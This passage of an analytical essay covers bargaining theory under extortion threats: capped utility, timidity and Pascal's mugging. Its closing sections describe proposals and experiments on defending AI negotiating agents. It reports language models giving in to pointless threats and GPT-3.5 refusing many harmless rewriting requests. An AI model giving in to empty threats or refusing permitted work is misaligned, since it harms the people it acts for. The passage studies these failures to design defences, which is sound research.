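500 + D = 2000(exp((10,000 − D)/2000) − 1),

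so D is about $6,904. The cap has cost Bob an extra $2,154.

Raising the payment by one dollar from the old settlement of $4,750 increases Alice's gain from agreement by one part in 5,250. If Bob's utility were linear, his gain would fall by the same proportion, and the product of their gains would stop rising. With the cap, his gain falls by only one part in about 25,600, because his utility curve is already nearly flat at $5,250. The product therefore keeps rising with the payment until the two proportions are equal, at about one part in 7,400.

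Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general version of this in 1981. Their theorem, as restated in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016), is that any given opponent gets more from a bargainer who is more risk averse over all gambles than from one who is less so. It applies when the possible agreements involve no risk. For Nash's solution, the result follows from the shape of the capped utility function. Let the victim's utility U be zero at the disagreement point, and let the cap replace U with f(U), where f is concave and f(0) = 0. At any point on a concave curve that starts at the origin, the slope is never more than the average slope up to that point. Losing another dollar therefore takes away a smaller proportion of the capped victim's gain than of the uncapped victim's, so the capped victim gives up more dollars.

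The theorem applies equally to the threatener. If Alice has the exponential utility function and Bob's utility is linear, Bob pays only $2,596. If both have the exponential function, the settlement returns to $4,750.

When Bob is unsure whether Alice will press the button, the disagreement point is a gamble for both. If they both put the chance at 0.1, the uncapped settlement is $475, a tenth of $4,750. The table compares the settlements with Alice's leverage. "Capped losses" means the curve that is steep at $10,000 and flattens towards zero. Bob makes a fixed payment throughout.

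| Bob's utility function | Leverage, p = 1 | Settlement, p = 1 | Leverage, p = 0.1 | Settlement, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $10,000 | $4,750 | $1,000 | $475 |
| Capped gains | $10,000 | $6,904 | $5,513 | $3,479 |
| Capped losses | $10,000 | $1,472 | $209 | $77 |

At a credence of 0.1, the cap on gains raises Alice's leverage and increases her expected share of it from 48% to 63%. The cap on losses lowers both.

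These figures aren't peculiar to Nash's formula. The main alternative is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the same result for it. Under this solution, Bob also pays $4,750 with linear utility, and he pays about $7,308 with the cap on gains.

### Which part of the curve matters

Rausser and Simon argue that the theorem is fragile. It compares two people when one is more averse than the other to every possible gamble, and its conclusion can fail if a few gambles involving very bad outcomes are left out. They show that for any bargainer there is another who is more averse to all the remaining gambles yet does better against every opponent. Nash's solution depends on aversion to gambles on outcomes worse than the settlement, especially gambles that might end in a breakdown.

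Their main example is a bargainer whose utility rises steeply over a tiny first share of the prize and then slowly and linearly over the rest. Suppose Bob gets 99% of his total utility from his first $100 and the last 1% evenly from the other $9,900. Among gambles that leave him with at least $100, he makes the same choices as someone with linear utility. But he would settle for $100 and let Alice take $9,900, because he badly wants an agreement and hardly cares which one.

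Someone who tested this Bob only on everyday gambles would conclude that he was risk neutral and would expect him to pay $4,750. A test of a proposed cap should therefore include gambles that could leave the victim as badly off as the threat would.

It is also odd that attitudes to risk should affect an agreement that contains no risk. Volij and Winter report Roth's explanation that the risk lies in the negotiation, since each party is unsure what the other will do and so thinks the talks might fail. They object that Nash's model doesn't include this probability of failure. They also show that this effect depends on expected utility theory. Under an alternative by the economist Menahem Yaari, in which people distort probabilities and value every dollar equally, greater aversion to risk doesn't change how two risk-averse bargainers divide a sum.

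Bob's extra $2,154 is therefore predicted only if he fears that holding out might end the talks. If he knew exactly which offers Alice would accept, he would only have to compare sure payments, and the cap doesn't change how he ranks those.

### When the settlement can be a gamble

A cap on losses does so well in the table only because Bob's payment has to be a fixed sum. Alice could instead offer him a lottery with a 47.5% chance that he hands over all his $10,000 and a 52.5% chance that he pays nothing. With capped losses, Bob finds this as good as paying about $1,277 for certain, which is better than the fixed settlement of $1,472. Alice expects to receive $4,750. Both prefer the lottery, and it is Nash's solution once the parties can agree on lotteries over Bob's money.

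On average, then, Bob pays what he would have paid with linear utility. Volij and Winter describe the same effect when two people bargain over a dollar. If both like risk, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for the whole dollar, however much they like risk. A cap on losses makes the victim like risk, and a threatener can use that to recover what she lost to the cap. She needs a lottery that they both trust and a victim who will hand over everything if he loses.

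Risk aversion can also be an advantage when an agreement involves a gamble that may turn out worse than having no agreement, an exception Volij and Winter credit to Roth and Rothblum (1982). Suppose two people are negotiating over their chances of winning a $10,000 prize. The loser gets nothing, and if they don't agree, each gets $1,000. If both have linear utility, they settle on equal chances. If one of them has square-root utility instead, the safe $1,000 is worth 32% as much to him as the prize, rather than 10%. The other has to offer him better odds, and Nash's solution gives him a 61% chance of winning.

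This exception rarely helps a victim of extortion. A threatener normally chooses a harm worse than anything the victim could suffer by agreeing, so risk aversion makes the victim more willing to agree.

### When both sides wait

Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* describes a different exception. Two people could produce something valuable together but first have to agree on how to share it. Each demands the same share, more than half, and waits for the other to concede. They produce nothing until one does, so delay hurts both. Neither knows how risk averse the other is. In equilibrium, more risk-averse people concede earlier.

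Osborne then asks what happens when some of a person's possible opponents become more risk averse. If everyone belongs to one population whose members meet at random, the less risk-averse people gain, as one would expect from Nash's theory. If the two sides come from separate populations, people do worse when their opponents become more risk averse.

In equilibrium, each side has to concede at a rate that keeps the other side willing to wait. If potential victims become more risk averse, they need a better chance of an early concession to make waiting worthwhile. The threateners therefore have to concede sooner, which benefits the victims. In one version of the game, less risk-averse people can gain by pretending to be more risk averse.

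Threateners and victims are usually different people, so the case with two populations seems closer to extortion. But the model fits a strike or a siege better than it fits Alice's button. In the model, the demands are fixed, nobody can offer a compromise, and the only harm comes from delay. The improvement also depends on threateners adjusting to what victims are like in general, so it wouldn't help a single victim who adopted a cap on gains that no threatener knew about. Osborne concludes that a more risk-averse opponent can help or hurt a bargainer, depending on how the negotiation works. This slightly weakens the case against caps on gains, because they are no longer guaranteed to raise the payment.

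### Evidence from experiments

Murnigham, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three experiments to test the theory's prediction that risk aversion harms a bargainer unless possible agreements are lotteries that could turn out worse than disagreement. They found modest support for it, but for the sums of money involved, focal points (divisions that stand out to both sides, such as an equal split) mattered more than attitudes to risk.

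Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, found that the disagreement point also matters less than theory predicts, even though their subjects had earned their disagreement payoffs rather than simply receiving them. The subjects bargained over a sum of money, and in about a quarter of cases one of them would have got more than half of it without an agreement, so an equal split would have made that person worse off.

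In the laboratory experiments in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, one party paid the other an agreed amount and took whatever was left of an uncertain total. The residual claimants sometimes benefited from bearing this risk, and the less risk-averse among them benefited most. The parties also failed to agree more often than when the total was certain.

The predicted settlements for Bob are therefore more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size. The laboratory stakes were also far smaller than everything a person owns, and the risk premium grows faster than the stakes, so a cap on gains may have a stronger effect in serious extortion than in these experiments. Nobody knows what focal point Alice and Bob would settle on. They might halve her first demand, which would reward her for starting high.

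### How large a threat to make

So far, the harm has been fixed. Suppose now that the threatener can choose how many units of harm, h, to threaten, as in Nash's extension. Each unit would cost $10 to inflict, and the victim would pay $1,000 to be certain of preventing it. The threatener is sure to carry out the threat if they don't agree, and both parties value each dollar equally. If the victim pays D, the threatener gains D + 10h compared with the disagreement point, and the victim gains 1,000h − D. The product is largest when the two gains are equal:

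D + 10h = 1,000h − D, so D = 495h.

The payment is proportional to the harm threatened, so the threatener should threaten as much harm as it can. It can get $49,500 if it can inflict at most 100 units, and $495 million if it can inflict a million.

Now put a cap on the harm but not on the payment. The victim's loss from h units is M(1 − exp(−h/s)), measured in the dollars it would pay to avoid it, with M = 1,000,000 and s = 1,000. The first unit still costs about $1,000. By the same reasoning,

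D = (M(1 − exp(−h/s)) − 10h) / 2.

Each extra unit now adds less to the victim's loss but still adds $10 to the threatener's cost. The payment stops rising when the two are equal:

(M/s) exp(−h/s) = 10, so h = s × ln(M/(10s)) = 1,000 × ln(100) ≈ 4,605.

At this point the victim's loss is $990,000 and the threatener's cost is $46,052, so half the difference is about $472,000. If the threatener can't inflict 4,605 units, it should threaten as many as it can.

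| Most harm the threatener can inflict | Payment without the cap | Best threat with the cap | Payment with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $49,500 | 100 units | $47,081 |
| 1,000 units | $495,000 | 1,000 units | $311,060 |
| 10,000 units | $4.95 million | 4,605 units | about $472,000 |
| 1 million units | $495 million | 4,605 units | about $472,000 |

The cap saves the victim about 5% of the payment against a threatener who can inflict only 100 units, and more than 99.9% against one who can inflict a million. It also reduces the harm inflicted if talks fail. A threatener who can inflict a million units would commit itself to inflicting all of them on an uncapped victim, but only 4,605 on a capped one. Threatening a capped victim with the full million would backfire, because carrying out the threat would cost the threatener $10 million, ten times the most the victim could lose. The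 threatener would then have more to fear from a breakdown than the victim would.

Making harm cheaper to inflict changes the best threat much more than it changes the payment. At a cent per unit, the best threat is about 11,500 units, but the payment is still just under $500,000. The payment cannot exceed M/2, whereas leverage over a victim who is certain of the threat can approach M.

If the cap also covered the victim's own payments, the threatener could get about $935,000 with a threat of about 5,540 units, because large payments would count for less too. The calculation assumes a fixed payment rather than a lottery.

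A threatener may have to invest in the ability to do harm before it can threaten anyone. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies two parties who first spend resources on weapons and then divide a disputed territory by a fixed rule. They spend more when the rule responds more to each party's prospects in a fight. When the parties are alike, a rule that gives both equal gains over fighting leaves them worse off than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which leaves them worse off than a rule that responds still less to threats. This ranking can fail when the parties are very different or the stakes are low. The paper concludes that norms against threats can save resources, even among parties who keep weapons.

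A cap on harm weakens the same incentive. Without the cap, each extra unit of capacity earns the threatener another $495, however much capacity it already has. If capacity cost $100 a unit, the threatener would profit from buying more without limit. With the cap, it would stop at about 1,560 units.

### Rules that depend on the units

The change-of-units test works for Nash's solution as well as for leverage. Dividing all of Bob's utilities by 10,000 divides his gain from every agreement by 10,000, so the same agreement still has the largest product of gains. Volij and Winter point out that the solution can also stay the same when the value of what is being divided changes, not just the units of utility. If two people with linear utility divide 50 poker chips worth a cent each, Nash's solution gives them 25 chips each, and it still does if the chips become worth two cents to only one of them.

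Other rules compare the parties' utilities directly. A utilitarian rule, which picks the outcome with the highest total utility, would give all 50 chips to the person who gets two cents for each. A rule that equalises the two gains would give that person only 16⅔ chips. Under either rule, multiplying one party's utility function by a constant changes the outcome, even though that party would still make the same choices.

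The CoCo ("cooperative–competitive") value, proposed by Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, is another such rule. It applies when the parties can pay each other. Each party first gets half of the largest total they could achieve together. Then they are compared in a hypothetical contest where each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, and the loser gives the winner half the margin. Alice and Bob can have $20,000 between them. In the contest, Alice would press the button and finish $9,500 ahead. Her CoCo value is $10,000 + $4,750, so Bob pays her $4,750, as in Nash's solution with linear utility.

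Now suppose that somebody halves Bob's utilities, so that his $10,000 counts as 5,000, and leaves Alice's alone.

| Rule | Bob pays, original units | Bob pays, his utilities halved |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution | $4,750 | $4,750 |
| Equal gains | $4,750 | $3,000 |
| CoCo value | $4,750 | $2,250 |
| Highest total utility | any amount gives the same total | everything he has |

Equal gains and the CoCo value award Alice less because Bob seems to have less to lose. Maximizing total utility gives her all the money because a dollar seems to do twice as much good in her hands as in his. Rescaling a victim's utility to run from 0 to 1 could therefore protect the victim under one rule and ruin it under another.

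For the CoCo value, the halved figures are a mistake. The rule treats the numbers as money that one party can hand to the other, so the harm should be measured by what Bob would pay to avoid it. If the harm were measured by a bounded utility with a range of 1, the loss from the button would look smaller than Alice's $500 cost, and Alice would get nothing under the rule. She would have no reason to accept that result, because Bob would still hand over $10,000 rather than let her press the button. A real cap does change the CoCo value, because it changes what the victim would pay. The formula for the capped payment in the previous section is also the CoCo value of that game.

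The CoCo value rewards people for finding new ways to hurt each other, since someone who invents a free way to do $1,000 of harm can claim $500 for not using it. The ROSE value is a more recent proposal meant to weaken this incentive. In the simplest case, one party chooses an action and the other can only pay. The first party gets as much as it could have made by acting purely for its own benefit, and the second keeps the rest of the largest total the two could reach. If pressing a button costs Alice $500, she wouldn't press it for her own benefit, so Bob pays her nothing. If a competitor of Bob's had offered her $700 to press it, she would make $200 by doing so, and Bob would pay her $200 not to. As long as Bob would rather pay than suffer the harm, its size doesn't affect the payment, so a cap on his utility makes no difference.

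The ROSE value removes the reward for harm that the threatener has no independent reason to inflict, but some kinds of conditional threat still work. It can also underpay honest sellers. A baker with a finished loaf he would otherwise throw away gets about a cent for it, so he has to agree on a price before he starts baking.

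## Decide what to cap and what the cap costs elsewhere

A cap on one good protects the victim less if the threatener can threaten something else he values. Suppose Bob minds losing a local forest as much as losing $100, and losing the local library as much as losing $60. Alice can burn down either, and he is certain that she will carry out her threat if he doesn't pay. Without a cap, she threatens the forest and gets up to $100. If he caps the forest's value at $10, she threatens the library instead and gets up to $60. The cap reduces his concern for the forest by 90% but her leverage by only 40%. If he gives her threat a 0.25 probability of being carried out, her leverage also falls by 40%, from $25 to $15.

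Lowering the forest's ceiling from $10 to zero would not reduce Alice's leverage further. Her leverage now depends on the library, so the next cap has to go there.

### Separate and joint caps

If Alice can burn down both, she can threaten both at once, so it matters whether each good has its own ceiling or one ceiling covers the total. The table shows the most Bob pays when he is certain of the threat.

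| Cap on harm | Alice can burn down only one | Alice can burn down both |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $160 |
| $10 on the forest | $60 | $70 |
| $10 on each | $10 | $20 |
| $10 on the two together | $10 | $10 |

With separate ceilings, each extra good Alice can threaten can add $10 to her leverage, so twenty goods could give her $200. The joint ceiling limits her leverage to $10 however many goods she can threaten.

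The effect of separate caps also depends on how one divides up the goods. If Alice can reach a thousand forests, a cap of $10 on each is a thousand times looser than a cap of $10 on all of them together. Kosonen's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, similarly distinguishes between capping how much each person's well-being counts before adding up the results and capping the total. The first method leaves the total unbounded because there may be any number of people, so a mugger can get past a cap on each person's suffering by naming enough victims.

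A drawback of the joint cap is that if the forest burns down by accident, that loss uses up the whole $10, and Bob would pay nothing to save the library from Alice or from faulty wiring. With separate caps, he would still pay $10.

Neither cap covers the money Bob pays with, so Alice could still threaten to take it. Capping money too would do little against a near-certain threat, because Bob would also care less about what he pays.

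### Where to set the cap

Suppose an agent manages a region's dams and treats each death as equal to a $1 million loss. One dam has a 1% chance of failing and killing 1,000 people, and repairing it would cost $1 million. The expected harm is ten deaths, or $10 million, so the agent should pay for the repair. But if its designers, worried about extortion, have made it count no disaster as worse than ten deaths, it values the expected harm at only $100,000 and doesn't repair the dam.

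The designers wanted this answer in a different case, where a saboteur demands $1 million and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that he will otherwise blow up a sound dam and kill 1,000 people. The numbers are the same as for the repair, so the agent refuses. Under the cap, the most it will pay to stop the saboteur is also the most it will pay for the repair.

The table compares several ceilings. In the last column, a mugger threatens to kill more people than any of the ceilings allows for, and the agent's credence in the threat is one in a billion.

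| Most deaths that count | Most it pays the saboteur | Repairs the dam? | Most it pays the mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | no | 1 cent |
| 100 | $1 million | only just | 10 cents |
| 1,000 | $10 million | yes | $1 |
| 8 billion | $10 million | yes | $8 million |
| No limit | $10 million | yes | everything it has |

With a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, the agent repairs the dam and the mugger gets only $1. But the ceiling gives no protection against the saboteur, and the agent would treat a pandemic that killed a million people as no worse than a burst dam. A ceiling of 8 billion deaths corrects that judgment but lets the mugger take $8 million.

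The reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* who objected that a very high bound is no bound in practice also said that a bound low enough to matter looks like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a few victims as about many. Kosonen points out that a mugger who kept coming back with the same offer might take all of a bounded agent's money.

### Timidity

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the general difficulty with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further exchange also multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting the promised 10^50,000 years.

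A theory is reckless if it implies that we should trade the first ticket for the last, and timid if it implies that we should refuse one of the exchanges however many years the devil offers. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

For an agent that maximises expected value, being timid is equivalent to having an upper bound on value. A lower bound makes the agent negatively timid, which some consider especially implausible. For example, an agent that counts at most ten deaths would choose a 50% chance of 1,000 deaths over a 51% chance of ten, because it counts both disasters as ten deaths and the larger one is slightly less likely.

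Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to answer the objection that even a slight drop in the chance of something enormous is a serious loss. The raffle has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a modification makes a win save 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of wins the mechanism fails and saves only 999. This seems a clear improvement. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such steps, the raffle saves 10^1003 lives in 99% of wins and nobody in the other 1%. If a timid theory ranks this raffle no higher than the original, it implies that at least one of the steps was not an improvement.

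Kosonen describes a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, heads means a large number of unhappy lives and tails means one person gets a lollipop. In the second, heads means a much larger number of unhappy lives and tails means two people get lollipops. An agent whose utility has a lower bound may prefer the second toss if both heads outcomes are near that bound.

Suppose the agent has an exponential cap on the disutility of unhappy lives, with a saturation scale of a million lives, and the first such life is as bad for it as losing $1 million. An increase from 30 million unhappy lives to 8 billion is then as bad for it as losing about 9 cents, so the agent would accept that increase in exchange for a lollipop worth 20 cents.

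Such an agent is hard to threaten, but a very small bribe could get it to allow great harm. If 30 million people were already living unhappy lives, someone could pay it 20 cents to let the number rise to 8 billion. A saturation scale of a trillion lives would prevent this, because the curve would be nearly straight from 30 million to 8 billion. But the agent would then have almost no protection against a threat to everyone on Earth.

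### Better for someone and worse for nobody

A bound also conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives somebody better prospects and nobody worse prospects. Kosonen shows that an agent violates this principle if it ranks outcomes by their total well-being and maximises a bounded function of that total.

Her first example uses the upper bound, but the same thing happens with a cap on losses. Suppose an agent must choose whether a stranger loses 5 units of well-being for certain or faces an even chance of losing 11, and the choice affects nobody else. The gamble has an expected loss of 5.5, so it is worse for the stranger if only expected well-being matters to them. But if the agent's disutility from a total loss of x is 1 − exp(−x/10), the certain loss has a disutility of 0.39 and the gamble an expected disutility of 0.33, so the agent chooses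 the gamble.

Kosonen shows that the conflict remains even if individuals have the same attitude to risk as the agent. Suppose a gamble is good for one woman, and the agent would approve of it if she were the only person alive. Suppose also that there are many other people whom her choice doesn't affect, and that they will have excellent lives in the case where she would win and neutral lives in the case where she would lose. Her gain would then add almost nothing, because the world would already be so close to the upper bound, while her loss would count in full. The agent therefore prefers that she not gamble, although gambling is better for her and makes no difference to anyone else.

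The objection matters for an agent acting for many people, but not for Bob when he is protecting his own money. It is also no reason to ignore tiny probabilities instead of bounding utility, because Kosonen finds that ignoring them violates the principle too. In her example, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration. Everyone enjoys the excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so the shot seems better for each of them even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

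### Reasons for a bound that have nothing to do with threats

In a coin version of McGee's series of bets, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The first bet loses 1 unit of utility if heads comes on the first flip and wins 6 if it comes on the second. The second bet loses 7 if heads comes on the second flip and wins 22 if it comes on the third. The third loses 23 on the third flip and wins 62 on the fourth, and the series continues this way.

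Each bet has an expected gain of exactly 1 unit, so the agent accepts them all. But it ends up 1 unit worse off no matter when heads first comes. If that happens on the third flip, for example, it wins 22 and loses 23. This guaranteed loss requires prizes that keep growing. If no prize can be worth more than 50 units, the series ends after a few bets, and the agent has some chance of finishing ahead.

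McGee conceded, in a passage that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes, that nobody can make infinitely many bets, but he thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices. A reader of the post compared the argument to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + .... Grouping the terms one way gives an endless sum of 1s, and another way gives an endless sum of −1s. Mathematicians conclude that the series has no sum, not that there is a largest number. Similarly, adding up the coin bets bet by bet gives a gain of 1 each time, while adding them up flip by flip gives a loss of 1. On this view, the agent's mistake is to judge an infinite bundle by adding up the expected values of its parts.

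Beckstead and Thomas present another problem for unbounded utility. Suppose an agent has played a St. Petersburg game with prizes in utility, and someone offers to exchange its winnings for another play of the same game. The winnings are finite, however large, and the new game has infinite expected utility, so the agent always accepts, even if it has to pay a fee. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory faces a similar problem, whether or not it uses expected utility. Under modest further assumptions, a reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff.

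The case for a bound is therefore as serious as the case against it. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) reviews part of this debate and finds that every consistent view is very strange. The arguments for a bound don't require a low one, so a designer persuaded by them could set it high enough to avoid the mistakes about dams and lollipops. The designer would then need some other protection against ordinary extortion.

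### Proposals for AI agents

In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that AI agents ignore any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold should be at least the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, which he suggests might be 10^−10 or less for a well-designed system, because a malfunction would better explain any evidence for a less likely outcome. He also recommends that agents keep a running estimate of how likely offers are to be deceptive, and he treats bounded utility as an optional addition.

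Razdan raises three objections to relying on a bound. An agent with unbounded goals is not obviously irrational, and choosing a utility function to suit the theory seems ad hoc. A mugger might also offer something that raises the bound itself, such as a longer life or more computing power.

The threshold does not stop the saboteur, whose threat has a credence of 1%. It stops a mugger whose threat has a credence below 10^−10, but one whose threat has a credence of one in a billion could still take everything from an agent with unbounded utility. Kosonen notes more generally that a gamble just above any threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it. A bound is therefore more useful alongside a threshold than the word "optional" suggests. Razdan reports no experiments.

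*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* opens with a story about a machine that changes its own goals to deal with blackmail. The machine gives itself an enormous disutility for giving in and makes sure potential blackmailers know.

A cap on harm reduces what the victim loses by refusing, while a penalty for giving in increases what it loses by paying. If the penalty is worth K dollars, leverage over a victim with linear utility falls from p × h to p × h − K. A $2,500 penalty would remove all of Alice's leverage over Bob at a credence of 0.25, but leave her with $6,500 at 0.9. Bob would need a $10,000 penalty to refuse at every credence.

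According to the paper, such a change usually makes sense only if the machine expects to do better by the standards of its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and they can at least partly observe the change. A cap adopted as a defence has to meet the same conditions. If Alice doesn't know about Bob's cap, she may make the threat anyway, and his refusal then exposes him to harm that he would once have paid to avoid.

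### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal makes a threat harmless to the victim without changing the victim's willingness to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a person who lets an AI agent negotiate for them. The person gives the agent an additional goal, such as preventing the threatener from burning her own money, and has it care about this as much as about preventing the real harm. The threatener can then threaten to burn her money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the money and no one else is harmed.

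Alice's button would injure 500 strangers, a harm that Bob minds as much as losing $5,000. The table compares a $2,000 ceiling on that harm with a surrogate goal, at a credence of 0.25. In the last row, the ceiling also applies to the surrogate goal.

| Bob's agent | Most it pays | If it refuses and Alice acts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $1,250 | she injures 500 strangers |
| Ceiling | $500 | she injures 500 strangers |
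| Surrogate goal | $1,250 | she burns money |
| Both | $500 | she burns money |

The ceiling helps when Alice knows about it and asks for less, but it doesn't make the injuries less serious. The surrogate goal removes the harm when bargaining fails, without reducing the payments.

Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money if both threats work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, which a cap could do. If the $2,000 ceiling covered only the injuries, Alice could get $500 by threatening the strangers and $1,250 by threatening to burn money, so she would switch to the harmless threat. Threateners' ability to switch targets is a weakness of capping one good, but here it would help Bob. However, if Alice ignored or didn't believe in the surrogate goal, the agent would be less willing to pay to protect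 the strangers.

### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models could adopt such a goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

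They asked each model for 20 responses per scenario and measured how often it gave in. The surrogate goal was successful if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They compared these methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
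- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model didn't know in the last step that the original threat was harmless.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

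Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where the model could stop money from burning and nobody had made a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. It also had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. GPT-3.5 refused so many of the rewriting requests that the three-step results cover only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

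The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were old by the time the paper appeared in 2026, so the success rates may not apply to current systems. The experiments also had no real threatener who could choose a target or raise a demand. They compared responses to pairs of matching threats and did not test how a model's willingness to give in changes as the threatened harm grows, which is what a cap would alter.

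In a preliminary finding, however, before the researchers adjusted their prompts, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to real ones. A pointless threat does the victim no harm, so under any utility function the victim should pay nothing to stop it. Models that respond this way are not reliably weighing the payment against the harm, so telling them to cap the disutility they assign to the harm might not change what they pay.

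Researchers could test a cap directly with a similar experiment, giving a model the same threat with larger and larger harms to see whether the amount it would pay levels off. They could also include cases like the dam, where a large harm is possible but nobody is threatening it, to see how much ordinary caution the cap removes.
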